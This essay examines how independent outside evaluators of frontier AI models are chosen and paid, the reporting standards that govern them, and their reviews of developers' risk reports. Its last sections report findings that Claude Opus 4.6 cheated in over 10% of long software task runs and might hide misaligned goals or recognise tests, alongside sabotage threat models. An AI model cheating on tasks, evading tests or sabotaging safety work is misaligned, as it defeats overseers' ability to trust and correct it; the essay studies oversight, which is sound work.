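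An evaluator can avoid the most obvious ownership conflict if neither it nor the developer owns shares in the other. An investment in the evaluator by the developer's competitor is a harder case. Anthropic invested in the AI company Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its assessors. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Joe Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that the announcements don't say whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still has its stake, it is part-owner of a company that assesses its rival, and it might gain from a harsh report on OpenAI.

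### Personal ties

METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the commentator SE Gyges (2026) compares this with the rules for accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they audit. Gyges thinks that under such rules METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

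Evaluators are often former employees of AI developers. Tom Cunningham, for example, left OpenAI for METR, which later credited him in a risk report that covered OpenAI. People who have worked at a frontier developer know where problems are likely to be, and few others do, so a ban on hiring them would make evaluations worse. But Koivula and Tlaie note that former employees often can't sell their shares in the company for some time after leaving, so changing jobs may not end the financial tie.

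An evaluator who is being considered for a job at the company under evaluation is more worrying than one who used to work there, because a candidate has a direct reason to please the company. A former employee may like or resent it. Bak-Coleman reports that METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic included an evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

### Choosing the tests and publishing the results

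Even if an evaluator designs its own tests, a developer that keeps copies of the questions can train its next model on them, which would make later scores mean little. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators therefore need privacy for their tests, just as developers need security for their models, and that without that privacy people can't fully trust the evaluators' independence or results.

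To protect its tests, SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and checks whether models do suspiciously worse on them than on the tasks it has shared. It also withholds the solutions to its other private tasks and reports only summary scores, so a developer can't tell which tasks its model failed. It forbids developers to train on any part of its tests.

Developers have more control over publication. In November 2025 OpenAI published illustrative excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. The excerpts let assessors use their work for non-commercial research and education, once OpenAI has approved publication in writing. OpenAI's confidential information includes its unreleased models, their outputs, and whatever the assessor created or discovered by using them. It also includes the terms of the agreement, so an assessor bound by that clause would need permission to tell readers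 how much control OpenAI had.

Another excerpt exempts non-commercial research based on a version that OpenAI has released to the public. An assessor could therefore repeat some of its tests after the launch and publish those results. It could not do so for a helpful-only version, which is never released to the public. Under the same excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

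SecureBio states that developers may not redact its results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. OpenAI's excerpts contain no such limit. SecureBio may have negotiated better terms, or it may be relying on OpenAI not to use all its powers.

A developer's right to suppress material is also a poor guide to how much it suppresses. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review. The terms for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) were better in one way, because METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Yet Anthropic removed most of the evidence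 that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR had seen much more for the second report than for the first, so there was also more to remove.

### The next invitation

Suppose the biosecurity group in the imagined release takes no payment, owns no shares and may publish whatever it likes. It reports that the model does help beginners, and the developer delays the launch. For its next model, the developer invites a different group. This breaks no agreement, and the developer doesn't have to explain its choice, but the biosecurity group now has no unreleased model to test. If its staff expect this, they may soften the report without anyone asking them to.

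A paid evaluator with a three-year contract that the developer can't cancel would depend less on the developer for continued work than an unpaid one that needs a new invitation for every model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines independence as holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. A strict reading would exclude nearly everyone who tests unreleased models, because they need the developer's cooperation to do the work.

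METR's history doesn't show how much this matters. Developers may have kept inviting METR because they value its candour or because that candour has caused them little trouble. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate was awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for slower progress, but investors may have welcomed it. A finding that prevented a developer's launch would be a better test of METR's independence.

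### What AEF-1 asks for

The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, published *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (AEF-1) on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. It is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete.

Its main condition on independence is that the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must also publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy, and disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. One checklist question is whether any staff working on the evaluation also work for the developer or its direct competitors. Other conditions concern access, control over the analysis, and what the evaluator publishes.

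The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) names Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters. SecureBio has published the most direct account of how it meets the standard.

| Part of AEF-1 | What SecureBio says it does |
|---|---|
| Access and resources | Tests versions as close as possible to the planned product, asks for versions without safeguards, and states publicly if its access was insufficient |
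| Conflicts of interest | Discloses funding and other conflicts, and lets no developer control its research |
| Control over the analysis | Chooses the methods, interprets the evidence and writes its own public report; the developer sees it in advance and can identify confidential business information |
| Methods and results | Publishes its results, the tools and settings, the model versions and the period of access |
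| Sensitive information | Withholds dangerous biological details and protected intellectual property, and states whether this materially affects its conclusions |

SecureBio adds some practices of its own, such as correcting errors publicly and publishing a separate report alongside the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. These are SecureBio's descriptions of its own conduct, and it helped write the standard, but some are specific enough for readers to check. For example, anyone can see whether a SecureBio report gives the period of access.

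### The critics' case

Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 misses conflicts of interest that other professions have long handled. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months, whereas AEF-1's employment question covers only the present. METR could therefore truthfully answer "No" while one of its evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic. American heart specialists who write treatment guidelines must count ties to a company whose product competes with one under review as conflicts. Specialists with such ties may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations the ties affect. AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose a competitor's stake in it but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling it.

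To show how these gaps combine, Bak-Coleman invents a man who founds an AI company with his sister and gives her his shares. He leaves to start an evaluation organisation, funded by the charity of his father, who has invested in the company. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. He also worries that a harsh report would end his chances of doing another evaluation. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

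An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), makes a broader complaint about the Forum's twelve member organisations. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has paid for much of the work on AI risk. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil money reached an environmental inspector through a charity with a different name. Under METR's own policy, the test for a conflict of interest is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust" in an assessment. Bak-Coleman thinks that test should apply to the whole network, since evaluators are of little use as public oversight if the public doesn't trust them.

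The criticism of the checklist is persuasive, and the Forum could address much of it by adding questions about recent jobs, job offers, relatives and donors' investments. The argument about donors is less conclusive, because it shows that the ties exist but not that they have changed any finding, or in which direction they would. A donor with Anthropic shares might prefer a mild report, while one who fears that AI will cause a catastrophe might prefer an alarming one. Curi (2026) notes in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some people attack evaluators specifically for their closeness to effective altruism. Suspicion of bias in either direction is enough to reduce trust, though, and disclosing donors' investments would at least let readers judge for themselves.

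Gyges is less concerned with donors than with METR's lack of authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the supervisors who work inside banks when he proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies. Bank supervisors have the authority of the state. Gyges argues that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff for the job. METR lists 25 technical staff, not counting its leaders. Gyges concludes that presenting METR as a meaningful check looks like an attempt to avoid real oversight.

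### How the evaluators answer

People involved in the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first post by pointing to AEF-1, and their response prompted the second post. In its September letter, the Forum had already addressed the problem of retaliation by asking for funding that would continue after unflattering findings and for protection against lawsuits.

METR's openness partly answers these concerns. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's list of disclosures, and Gyges learned of the shared office from a METR report. METR evidently discloses more than the checklist requires. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a report, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest, and readers who learn that an evaluator was discussing a job can't correct the findings for it.

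METR could also reply to Gyges that it has never claimed a regulator's powers, since it describes its mission as discovering and publishing evidence. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) develops a related idea. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, before either of Bak-Coleman's posts. It argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for evaluators simply to verify companies' claims, because companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify and there are no settled methods for testing them. A verdict therefore rests heavily on the evaluator's judgement, so the evidence behind it should be public.

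An evaluator's friends and donors would matter less if readers could examine the evidence themselves, but they can do so only where the developer allows publication. Six weeks after Cotra's essay, METR released the assessment from which Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence. Readers of that report have to rely on METR's judgement, so METR's independence matters more.

### Proposed remedies

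Koivula and Tlaie want to stop developers from choosing and paying their own evaluators. They propose that frontier developers put about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. In 2025, Koivula and Tlaie estimated this contribution at $10 million to $50 million per company, roughly what large American companies pay their auditors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would move to a different developer after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference.

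This would deal with payment but not with access, because a developer could still be slow to help an assessor it disliked. Developers could also stop contributing unless a law required them to continue. Rotation requires many qualified groups, and the field is small.

Under an accreditation system, an outside body would decide which evaluators are qualified. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes one institution to handle both accreditation and funding. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* records a workshop that the EU's AI Office held on the qualifications and independence to expect of evaluators. An accreditor needs to know what good work looks like, but evaluation methods are still unsettled, so it may end up checking paperwork. The Center for Democracy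 and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. For instance, a developer could use an accredited but shallow assessment to deflect criticism.

American legislators have taken most interest in independent verification organisations (IVOs), licensed groups of experts that would check whether an AI system meets set criteria for safety and trustworthiness. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) say each finding should apply only to a particular version and use of a system. A model might need verification for screening job applicants but not for drafting emails. The paper also recommends that lawmakers set the criteria for which systems need checking, so that the decision doesn't depend on an IVO's own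 views about risk.

In September 2026, California passed SB 813, a law on IVOs. A state agency will designate organisations that demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods, but the law doesn't require any developer to use one. If developers can choose among licensed IVOs, the IVOs may compete for business by being lenient. Connecticut's pilot programme partly avoids this, because the state selects up to five IVOs and sets the risk standards. Kalkar and colleagues worry that companies are already signing agreements with their chosen evaluators before the surrounding institutions exist, which makes it easier for industry to capture the system.

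Government evaluators do not need donors or clients and can see classified information, but they are less independent than this suggests. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk published by FAR.AI, counts AISI as a "second party", along with OpenAI's red-teaming network. It associates the greatest independence with outsiders, such as journalists, users and researchers, who report flaws on their own initiative. A government may also want its country's AI companies to succeed, and a new minister can change what its evaluators study. The American institute gained early access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through voluntary agreements with the companies. If a legislature gave government evaluators a legal right to test unreleased models, they would not depend on companies to invite them back.

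## What an evaluation report must disclose

Readers who doubt an evaluator's independence can still judge its findings if the report gives enough detail. Suppose the imagined developer's system card covers the biosecurity group's work in one sentence: "The model scored 60% on a virology troubleshooting test and therefore gives beginners no serious help."

If a report gives only a model's score of 60% on a virology test, readers can't tell whether that is high or low, because trained virologists might score 40% or 90%. The evaluators may have tested a checkpoint that refused a third of the questions. They may also have allowed only one attempt without tools, when a real user could try many times and search the internet.

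The number of questions matters too. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation and industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival model that scores 87% may be no better.

The sentence also leaves out how the group got from the score to the conclusion. If the group would have reached the same conclusion whether the score was 30% or 90%, the test contributed nothing to it.

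### STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for what such reports should contain. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". The first version, from August 2025, covers only benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, partly because agreement on danger thresholds seemed greater there than in many other fields.

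The standard grew out of a checklist that one of the authors, Luca Righetti, had written for analysing such reports. The three lead authors expanded the checklist independently, then merged their drafts. They revised the result after comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people then tried a near-final version on two recent model reports, and the team clarified the wording in response. Four of the eight authors worked for METR or SecureBio, so evaluators had a large part in writing the standard.

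STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories.

| Category | Criteria | What the report should give |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat model, the scores that would indicate danger or safety, and an example question with an answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of questions, the origin of the answer key, and how graders worked and how far they agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the active safeguards, and the methods used to draw out performance |
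| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, the uncertainty and number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Human scores and who took the test, or a reason for having none and another comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, a short-term forecast, the time for review before release, and any disagreements |

Some criteria are alternatives, because the requirements depend on whether people or a model marks the test and on whether the test has a human baseline. A single evaluation therefore normally has to meet at most 23 criteria.

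Each criterion has a minimum and some further requirements. A report gets no points for a criterion if it misses any part of the minimum, half a point if it meets the minimum, and one point if it also meets all or most of the further requirements. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion that applies.

Under STREAM, only information in the report itself counts, even if the paper that introduced the benchmark contains the missing details. This spares readers a search through several documents, but a system card gets no credit for details that an outside evaluator publishes separately. STREAM also grades only the reporting. A badly designed test can get full marks if the developer describes it fully, so a high score isn't evidence that a model is safe.

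### One criterion in practice

One criterion concerns how far a test can show that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability. To meet the minimum, a report must state whether a score could be strong evidence either way, or state that the test isn't central to the safety assessment. For full credit, a report that relies on the test must also give the relevant score ranges, justify them, and state whether the evaluators chose them before or after running the test.

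With invented figures, this entry for the imagined release would fail:

> The model scored 35% on our virology troubleshooting test, slightly more than its predecessor.

The entry would earn half a point if the group added that a low score is strong evidence that the model lacks the skill. This version would earn the full point:

> Before testing, we decided that a score below 40% would be strong evidence that the model cannot give expert-level troubleshooting advice. Biology undergraduates average 40%, and our multiple-choice questions are easier than real laboratory problems. A higher score would not have proved the model dangerous, but it would have led us to run an uplift study. The model scored 35%.

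The better entry is only four sentences long. It also gives critics something specific to dispute, such as whether undergraduates are the right comparison.

### Three reports from 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these because they were among the most detailed available. The developers published all three between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so the study measured usual practice at the time, not compliance with a known standard.

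For most tests, two analysts independently graded the report's entry, but only one made the initial assessment of the Gemini report. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, sometimes by majority vote, and sent the results to the companies for comment. All three had also helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others could reasonably grade some entries differently.

Reed and colleagues looked for the best entry on each of 23 criteria across the three reports. Eight criteria were fully satisfied in at least one report, eight earned partial credit at best, and seven were not met in any report.

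Individual entries did much worse than this combined best. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. The best entry in the Claude report met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. By STREAM's rule, none of the reports contained enough information for independent scrutiny.

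Some of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people, so readers could see that it had improved but not how capable it was. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

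In the o3 report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on that virology test, which OpenAI ran with one correct choice per question. When SecureBio, which created the test, required the models to pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have hidden a real improvement, so reports should describe the format used. OpenAI can hardly be blamed for not mentioning the difference, because SecureBio published its recommended format after the o3 report. OpenAI did explain clearly that it had changed ProtocolQA from multiple choice to open-ended answers.

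Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons and gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions required the model to recall facts or to plan.

None of the three reports included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic had published thresholds for individual tests but had not explained how the results would combine into a higher risk rating. Other gaps would have been easy to fill, because a developer can copy the number of questions, and often the human scores, from the paper that introduced a benchmark.

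### Newer reports and other kinds of test

Some later reports disclose much more. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 gives the dates of access, the number of questions in its virology test (322) and the refusal rates. It states that the API's biological filters were off. It also compares the model with human experts and notes that many of them answered only some of the questions.

Some of this detail keeps readers from misinterpreting the results. In a set of protein-design tasks, GPT-5.5 often refused but then supplied much of the answer. On one task it refused in every run and still scored above zero. A reader who saw only the refusal rate would overestimate the model's safety.

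The report is weaker on interpretation. It does not specify what score would have led to a different conclusion. It gives the virology result as 52.0% ± 0.3% over at least ten runs, without stating next to the figure whether the margin is a standard error or a confidence interval. SecureBio's staff helped write STREAM, so SecureBio's reports are probably better than average.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a database of about 102,000 published results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the token limit, was missing. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same thing, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of these settings and the developers' contained none.

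For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. These figures cover AI benchmarks in general, not just tests of dangerous capabilities. Reuel and colleagues also drew on standardised records from a community database, so some details missing there may appear in the original reports. Even so, the figures suggest that readers can rarely check one published score against another.

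STREAM's first version doesn't fully cover uplift studies, but McCaslin and colleagues added preliminary advice on them, including that evaluators should report how they chose the task and whether they consulted specialists. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) goes further, with 33 guidelines based on practice in medicine, psychology and other fields. It covers problems that don't arise with question sets, such as people in the comparison group secretly using AI or the developer updating the model halfway through. It also proposes a strict significance level of 0.005 for new claims that AI caused an effect.

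For evaluations of safeguards, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends reporting how easily people can get past the safeguards and how often they block harmless requests. A filter that blocks every biology question would stop all misuse but make the model useless to biologists. The GovAI report also recommends separate results for each major way of offering a model, because a developer may use different safeguards on different platforms or for different customers.

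### OpenAI's six items and the Canadian advice

In May 2026 OpenAI asked for six things in third-party reports on agents:

- **Claim:** which of OpenAI's three kinds of claim (capability, safeguard or comparison) the evaluation tests.
- **Content:** enough about the tasks for readers to understand which skills or failures they test.
- **System:** the model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards.
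- **Budget:** the number of turns, tokens and attempts, the time, the cost, and where relevant the expected cost per success.
- **Elicitation:** the methods used, and how closely the test matches the broader claim.
- **Validity checks:** how evaluators looked for problems such as reward hacking and contamination, and how any confirmed cases affected the score.

ISED advises evaluators of all kinds, whatever test they run, to disclose at least their purpose, their methods, the system's specifications, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest. The three sets of recommendations overlap as follows.

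| Information | STREAM | OpenAI | ISED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Threat model and capability | Type of claim | Purpose and context of use |
| Test content | Format, number of items, example | Tasks and skills tested | Description of the data |
| System tested | Version and safeguards | Version, tools, harness, safeguards | Version, settings, prompts |
| Budget | Limits on time or tokens | Detailed list, including cost | Not listed |
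| Validity checks | Mainly grading and refusals | Reward hacking, sandbagging and others | Checks on automatic marking |
| Statistical uncertainty | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Human baseline | Yes, or a reason for omitting it | Not listed | Not listed |
| Evidence that would change the conclusion | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Conflicts of interest | Only some affiliations | Not listed | Yes |

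The standards differ partly because they suit different kinds of evaluation. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM for question sets, and none of its criteria requires a check for reward hacking or evaluation awareness. OpenAI's list is better suited to agents, which can cheat in more ways and improve with a larger budget. But a report could include all six of OpenAI's items and still omit the margin of error and any comparison with human performance.

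OpenAI's list also omits how the developer used the result. STREAM includes this and also asks how long the safety team had to consider the results before release. These details help readers judge whether the evaluation could have affected the decision to release.

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) adopts the elicitation item from OpenAI's list as part of a short record to attach to every score. OpenAI has also helped found the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards and established frameworks into practical criteria for assessors. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the list's items as the kind of practice that such work could standardise.

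### When openness does harm

Publishing an evaluation in full can be dangerous. A report that describes exactly how testers got past a model's safeguards is also instructions for attackers, and a test on biological weapons may contain answers that nobody should publish. Even harmless test questions, once published, can end up in later models' training data.

If evaluators withhold the prompts and tools they used, outsiders can't tell whether a low score means the model is weak or the evaluators didn't try hard enough to draw out its abilities. Outsiders also can't repeat the test or find mistakes the evaluators missed.

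Safety concerns apply to only part of what a report should contain. Publishing the number of questions, the graders' qualifications, the margin of error or the time allowed for review would hardly help an attacker. The danger comes mostly from publishing example questions, elicitation methods, threat models and successful attacks. Safety concerns therefore don't justify most of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found, although they may help explain why no report gave example questions or full details of elicitation.

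The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on biological evaluations sorts information into three tiers. The public would get the research question, the general methods, the main findings and the study's limitations. Trusted groups, such as government agencies and selected researchers, would also get full threat models and details of how evaluators enhanced the model's performance. Specific vulnerabilities and private datasets would go only to those who need them, such as the developer. ISED describes similar tiers for the public, trusted bodies and developers.

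The Forum's tiers conflict with STREAM mainly over elicitation. For full credit, STREAM requires a detailed public account of the elicitation methods, whereas the Forum would publish only general principles or the hours spent. The Forum acknowledges that many experts wanted these methods to be public but that there wasn't enough agreement. The two are closer on threat models than they appear. STREAM's own example describes a small group of novices with about $15,000 who want to make a dangerous pathogen, but it leaves out the steps they would take, so readers can judge whether the test is relevant without the report giving an attacker much help.

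### Ways to disclose selectively

Redacting part of an example is the simplest compromise. An evaluator can remove a pathogen's name and the key steps but leave enough to show how difficult the question is and what form the answer takes. SecureBio did this with one of GPT-5.5's answers, replacing the dangerous objective and the correct tools with bracketed descriptions. Publishing one question also carries much less risk of contamination than publishing the whole test. Readers still have to trust that the example is typical, so STREAM asks evaluators to state whether it is.

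To deal with leaked test questions, ISED recommends something close to SecureBio's practice, in which evaluators publish part of a test, keep the rest private and compare a model's scores on the two parts. ISED suggests that evaluators may have to keep a large share private, because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training. Withholding that much protects the test well but leaves outsiders less to inspect.

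STREAM also allows attestation, in which a developer gives the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then makes a statement for the public report. This works best for facts, such as whether the evaluators tested a version without safeguards. It works less well for judgements, such as whether the evaluators tried hard enough to elicit a capability, because readers then have to trust a second organisation that may have had only a few days to look. A statement that only confirms receipt of the details would be of little use. STREAM gives credit for attested information, so the public may be able to check much more of one report than of another with the same score.

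The Forum's brief mentions a proposal by some experts to make disclosure depend on the result. Evaluators would publish more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, since there should be less to hide and outsiders have good reason to check the claim. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, they might publish little beyond the overall risk level. The claims that developers most want to make would then get the most scrutiny. But if evaluators have underestimated a model, they may publish details that help someone misuse it. An unusually short report could also alert attackers to a dangerous model.

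Evaluators can also delay publishing details of attacks on safeguards. The Forum suggests that they could share a vulnerability more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. Delay suits a weakness in a filter, but not information about a pathogen, which is just as dangerous a year later.

Evaluators can reduce the harm from any omission by explaining what it prevents readers from concluding. For example, *Benchmark Contamination* proposes that evaluators who can't publish how they generate new questions should name a date after which scores are no longer comparable. SecureBio's statements on whether its redactions matter serve the same purpose. SecureBio decides which biological details to withhold by using a published set of prompts that it thinks models should refuse, or by consulting people in universities, civil society and government. This limits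 both its own discretion and the developer's.

Commercial secrecy is harder to justify to the public. OpenAI makes its six items "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", which could cover trade secrets as well as instructions for making a weapon. STREAM also lets developers keep proprietary methods out of the public report if an independent body attests to them. ISED lists misuse, safety and test validity as reasons for withholding information, but not commercial interests. Developers have legitimate secrets, but readers should be more suspicious of an omission that protects a product than of one that protects the public. Evaluators could state the reason for each omission, which would rarely reveal anything sensitive.

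## Outside reviews of a developer's own risk report

A developer that won't publish some of its evidence can still show it to outside reviewers and let them publish an opinion. These reviewers run few or no tests. They read the developer's argument about risk and judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion, which the Frontier Model Forum counts as a form of confirmation. In the imagined release, the biosecurity group would spend its weeks on the developer's risk report and data, and might never query the model.

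A review is useful for claims that outsiders can't easily test, because the experiment costs too much or because the claim is about how the company trains and monitors its models.

### The gpt-oss experiments

According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's paper on its downloadable model gpt-oss, developers of other recent downloadable models had estimated harm from how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Attackers can train those refusals away or train the model directly for harm. OpenAI therefore trained gpt-oss in these ways itself, to see whether it could reach the "High" danger level that the company's safety policy defines for biology and chemistry or for cybersecurity. METR and other outsiders reviewed these experiments, which were too costly for them to repeat.

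The reviewers first saw a draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from the same procedure applied to another model, o4-mini. They saw these early enough for their advice to affect the gpt-oss experiments. OpenAI wanted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days and that concerned elicitation or further tests relevant to catastrophic risk. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. The threat model did not cover better-resourced groups, such as a biology start-up that retrained the model and published the result.

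METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine of them, while METR's table lists eight as adopted. The difference is probably an urgent item that METR considered only partly addressed.

Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, the test about laboratory protocols. OpenAI's o3, which was close to the "High" level, had beaten experts on all of the four biology tests except ProtocolQA. An early version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI reran every model on a corrected one. It also added training data that resembled the test more closely, published figures on refusals, and specified the attacker's resources. METR had asked to see how scores rose with extra computation in both biology and cybersecurity, but OpenAI published this for one test.

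OpenAI only partly addressed one item, a request for clear criteria for "High" capability. It replied that it makes this decision through a holistic process. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or explain how it had set them. The reviewers could therefore improve the measurements, but they did not know which results would have changed OpenAI's decision.

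### The pilot sabotage report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined a broader argument. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, in which a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It considered nine general routes to such a catastrophe, such as a model undermining safety research or operating outside the company's control. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable on very complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have lasting dangerous goals.

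From 20 August 2025, a small METR team read the unredacted report, a draft review by another team at Anthropic, sample data from tests of the model's behaviour, and internal evidence about its autonomy. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its judgement would depend on, including that Anthropic had not penalised the model for writing down misaligned reasoning.

Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible training pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of the report.

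METR judged each major claim on three dimensions:

- **Adequacy of information:** whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly, or left gaps that it could easily fill.
- **Analytical rigour:** whether the reasoning supported the claim and Anthropic was suitably confident in it.
- **Agreement:** whether METR believed that strong evidence supported the claim, in the report *or from other sources*.

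METR also graded each of its objections as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to affect the main conclusion. A significant issue adds real uncertainty to a claim without overturning the main conclusion, and a critical issue is serious enough that METR disagrees with that conclusion.

METR agreed that the risk was low and found no critical issues. An earlier draft of its review had listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed three significant and nine minor ones. Two of the three significant issues were related. METR thought that Opus 4 might hide bad intentions, or recognise a test, without reasoning about either in writing, so Anthropic's monitoring and behavioural tests were weaker evidence than it claimed. The third was that Anthropic had not explained how complicated some kinds of sabotage would be. METR still considered hidden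 misalignment unlikely, partly because Opus 4's capabilities were limited. That reason would carry less weight for stronger models.

### Claude Opus 4.6

METR began its next review on 11 February 2026, six days after the launch of Claude Opus 4.6. It again saw an unredacted report and a draft internal review, and asked Anthropic questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* has two versions because Anthropic revised its report in response to the first. The revisions removed two significant and six minor issues from METR's list. METR recommends the first version because it assesses the report as Anthropic originally submitted it.

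METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it had two major objections. Anthropic relied on artificial scenarios to look for misaligned goals but had not studied in depth whether the model recognised them as artificial. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. In METR's own work, Opus 4.6 had cheated in more than 10% of runs on a set of long software tasks. METR was therefore uncertain about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

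METR's other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of how capable the model might be when working alone. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR did not trust to catch dangerous new abilities.

Anthropic's private answers resolved some of METR's doubts. In one, Anthropic disclosed that an experiment testing whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. This left METR slightly less worried about that skill but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undiscovered faults.

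METR would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic didn't have this evidence when it decided to release the model. A few weeks without a major incident are also better evidence against clumsy misbehaviour than against a tendency that rarely appears. Among other changes, METR recommended that Anthropic expand monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent, from 10% of activity to nearly all of it.

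### How METR judges redactions

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on what it planned to remove from the pilot report. METR used the same four criteria for the Opus 4.6 report.

| Criterion | Question | Pilot report | Opus 4.6 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did Anthropic remove, and how much? | Small cuts about training, data filtering, differences between models, and internal research | Five passages, each marked with a footnote |
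| Justification | Do the stated reasons hold up? | Yes: preventing misuse and protecting commercial information | Mostly, but METR would have labelled one cut more precisely |
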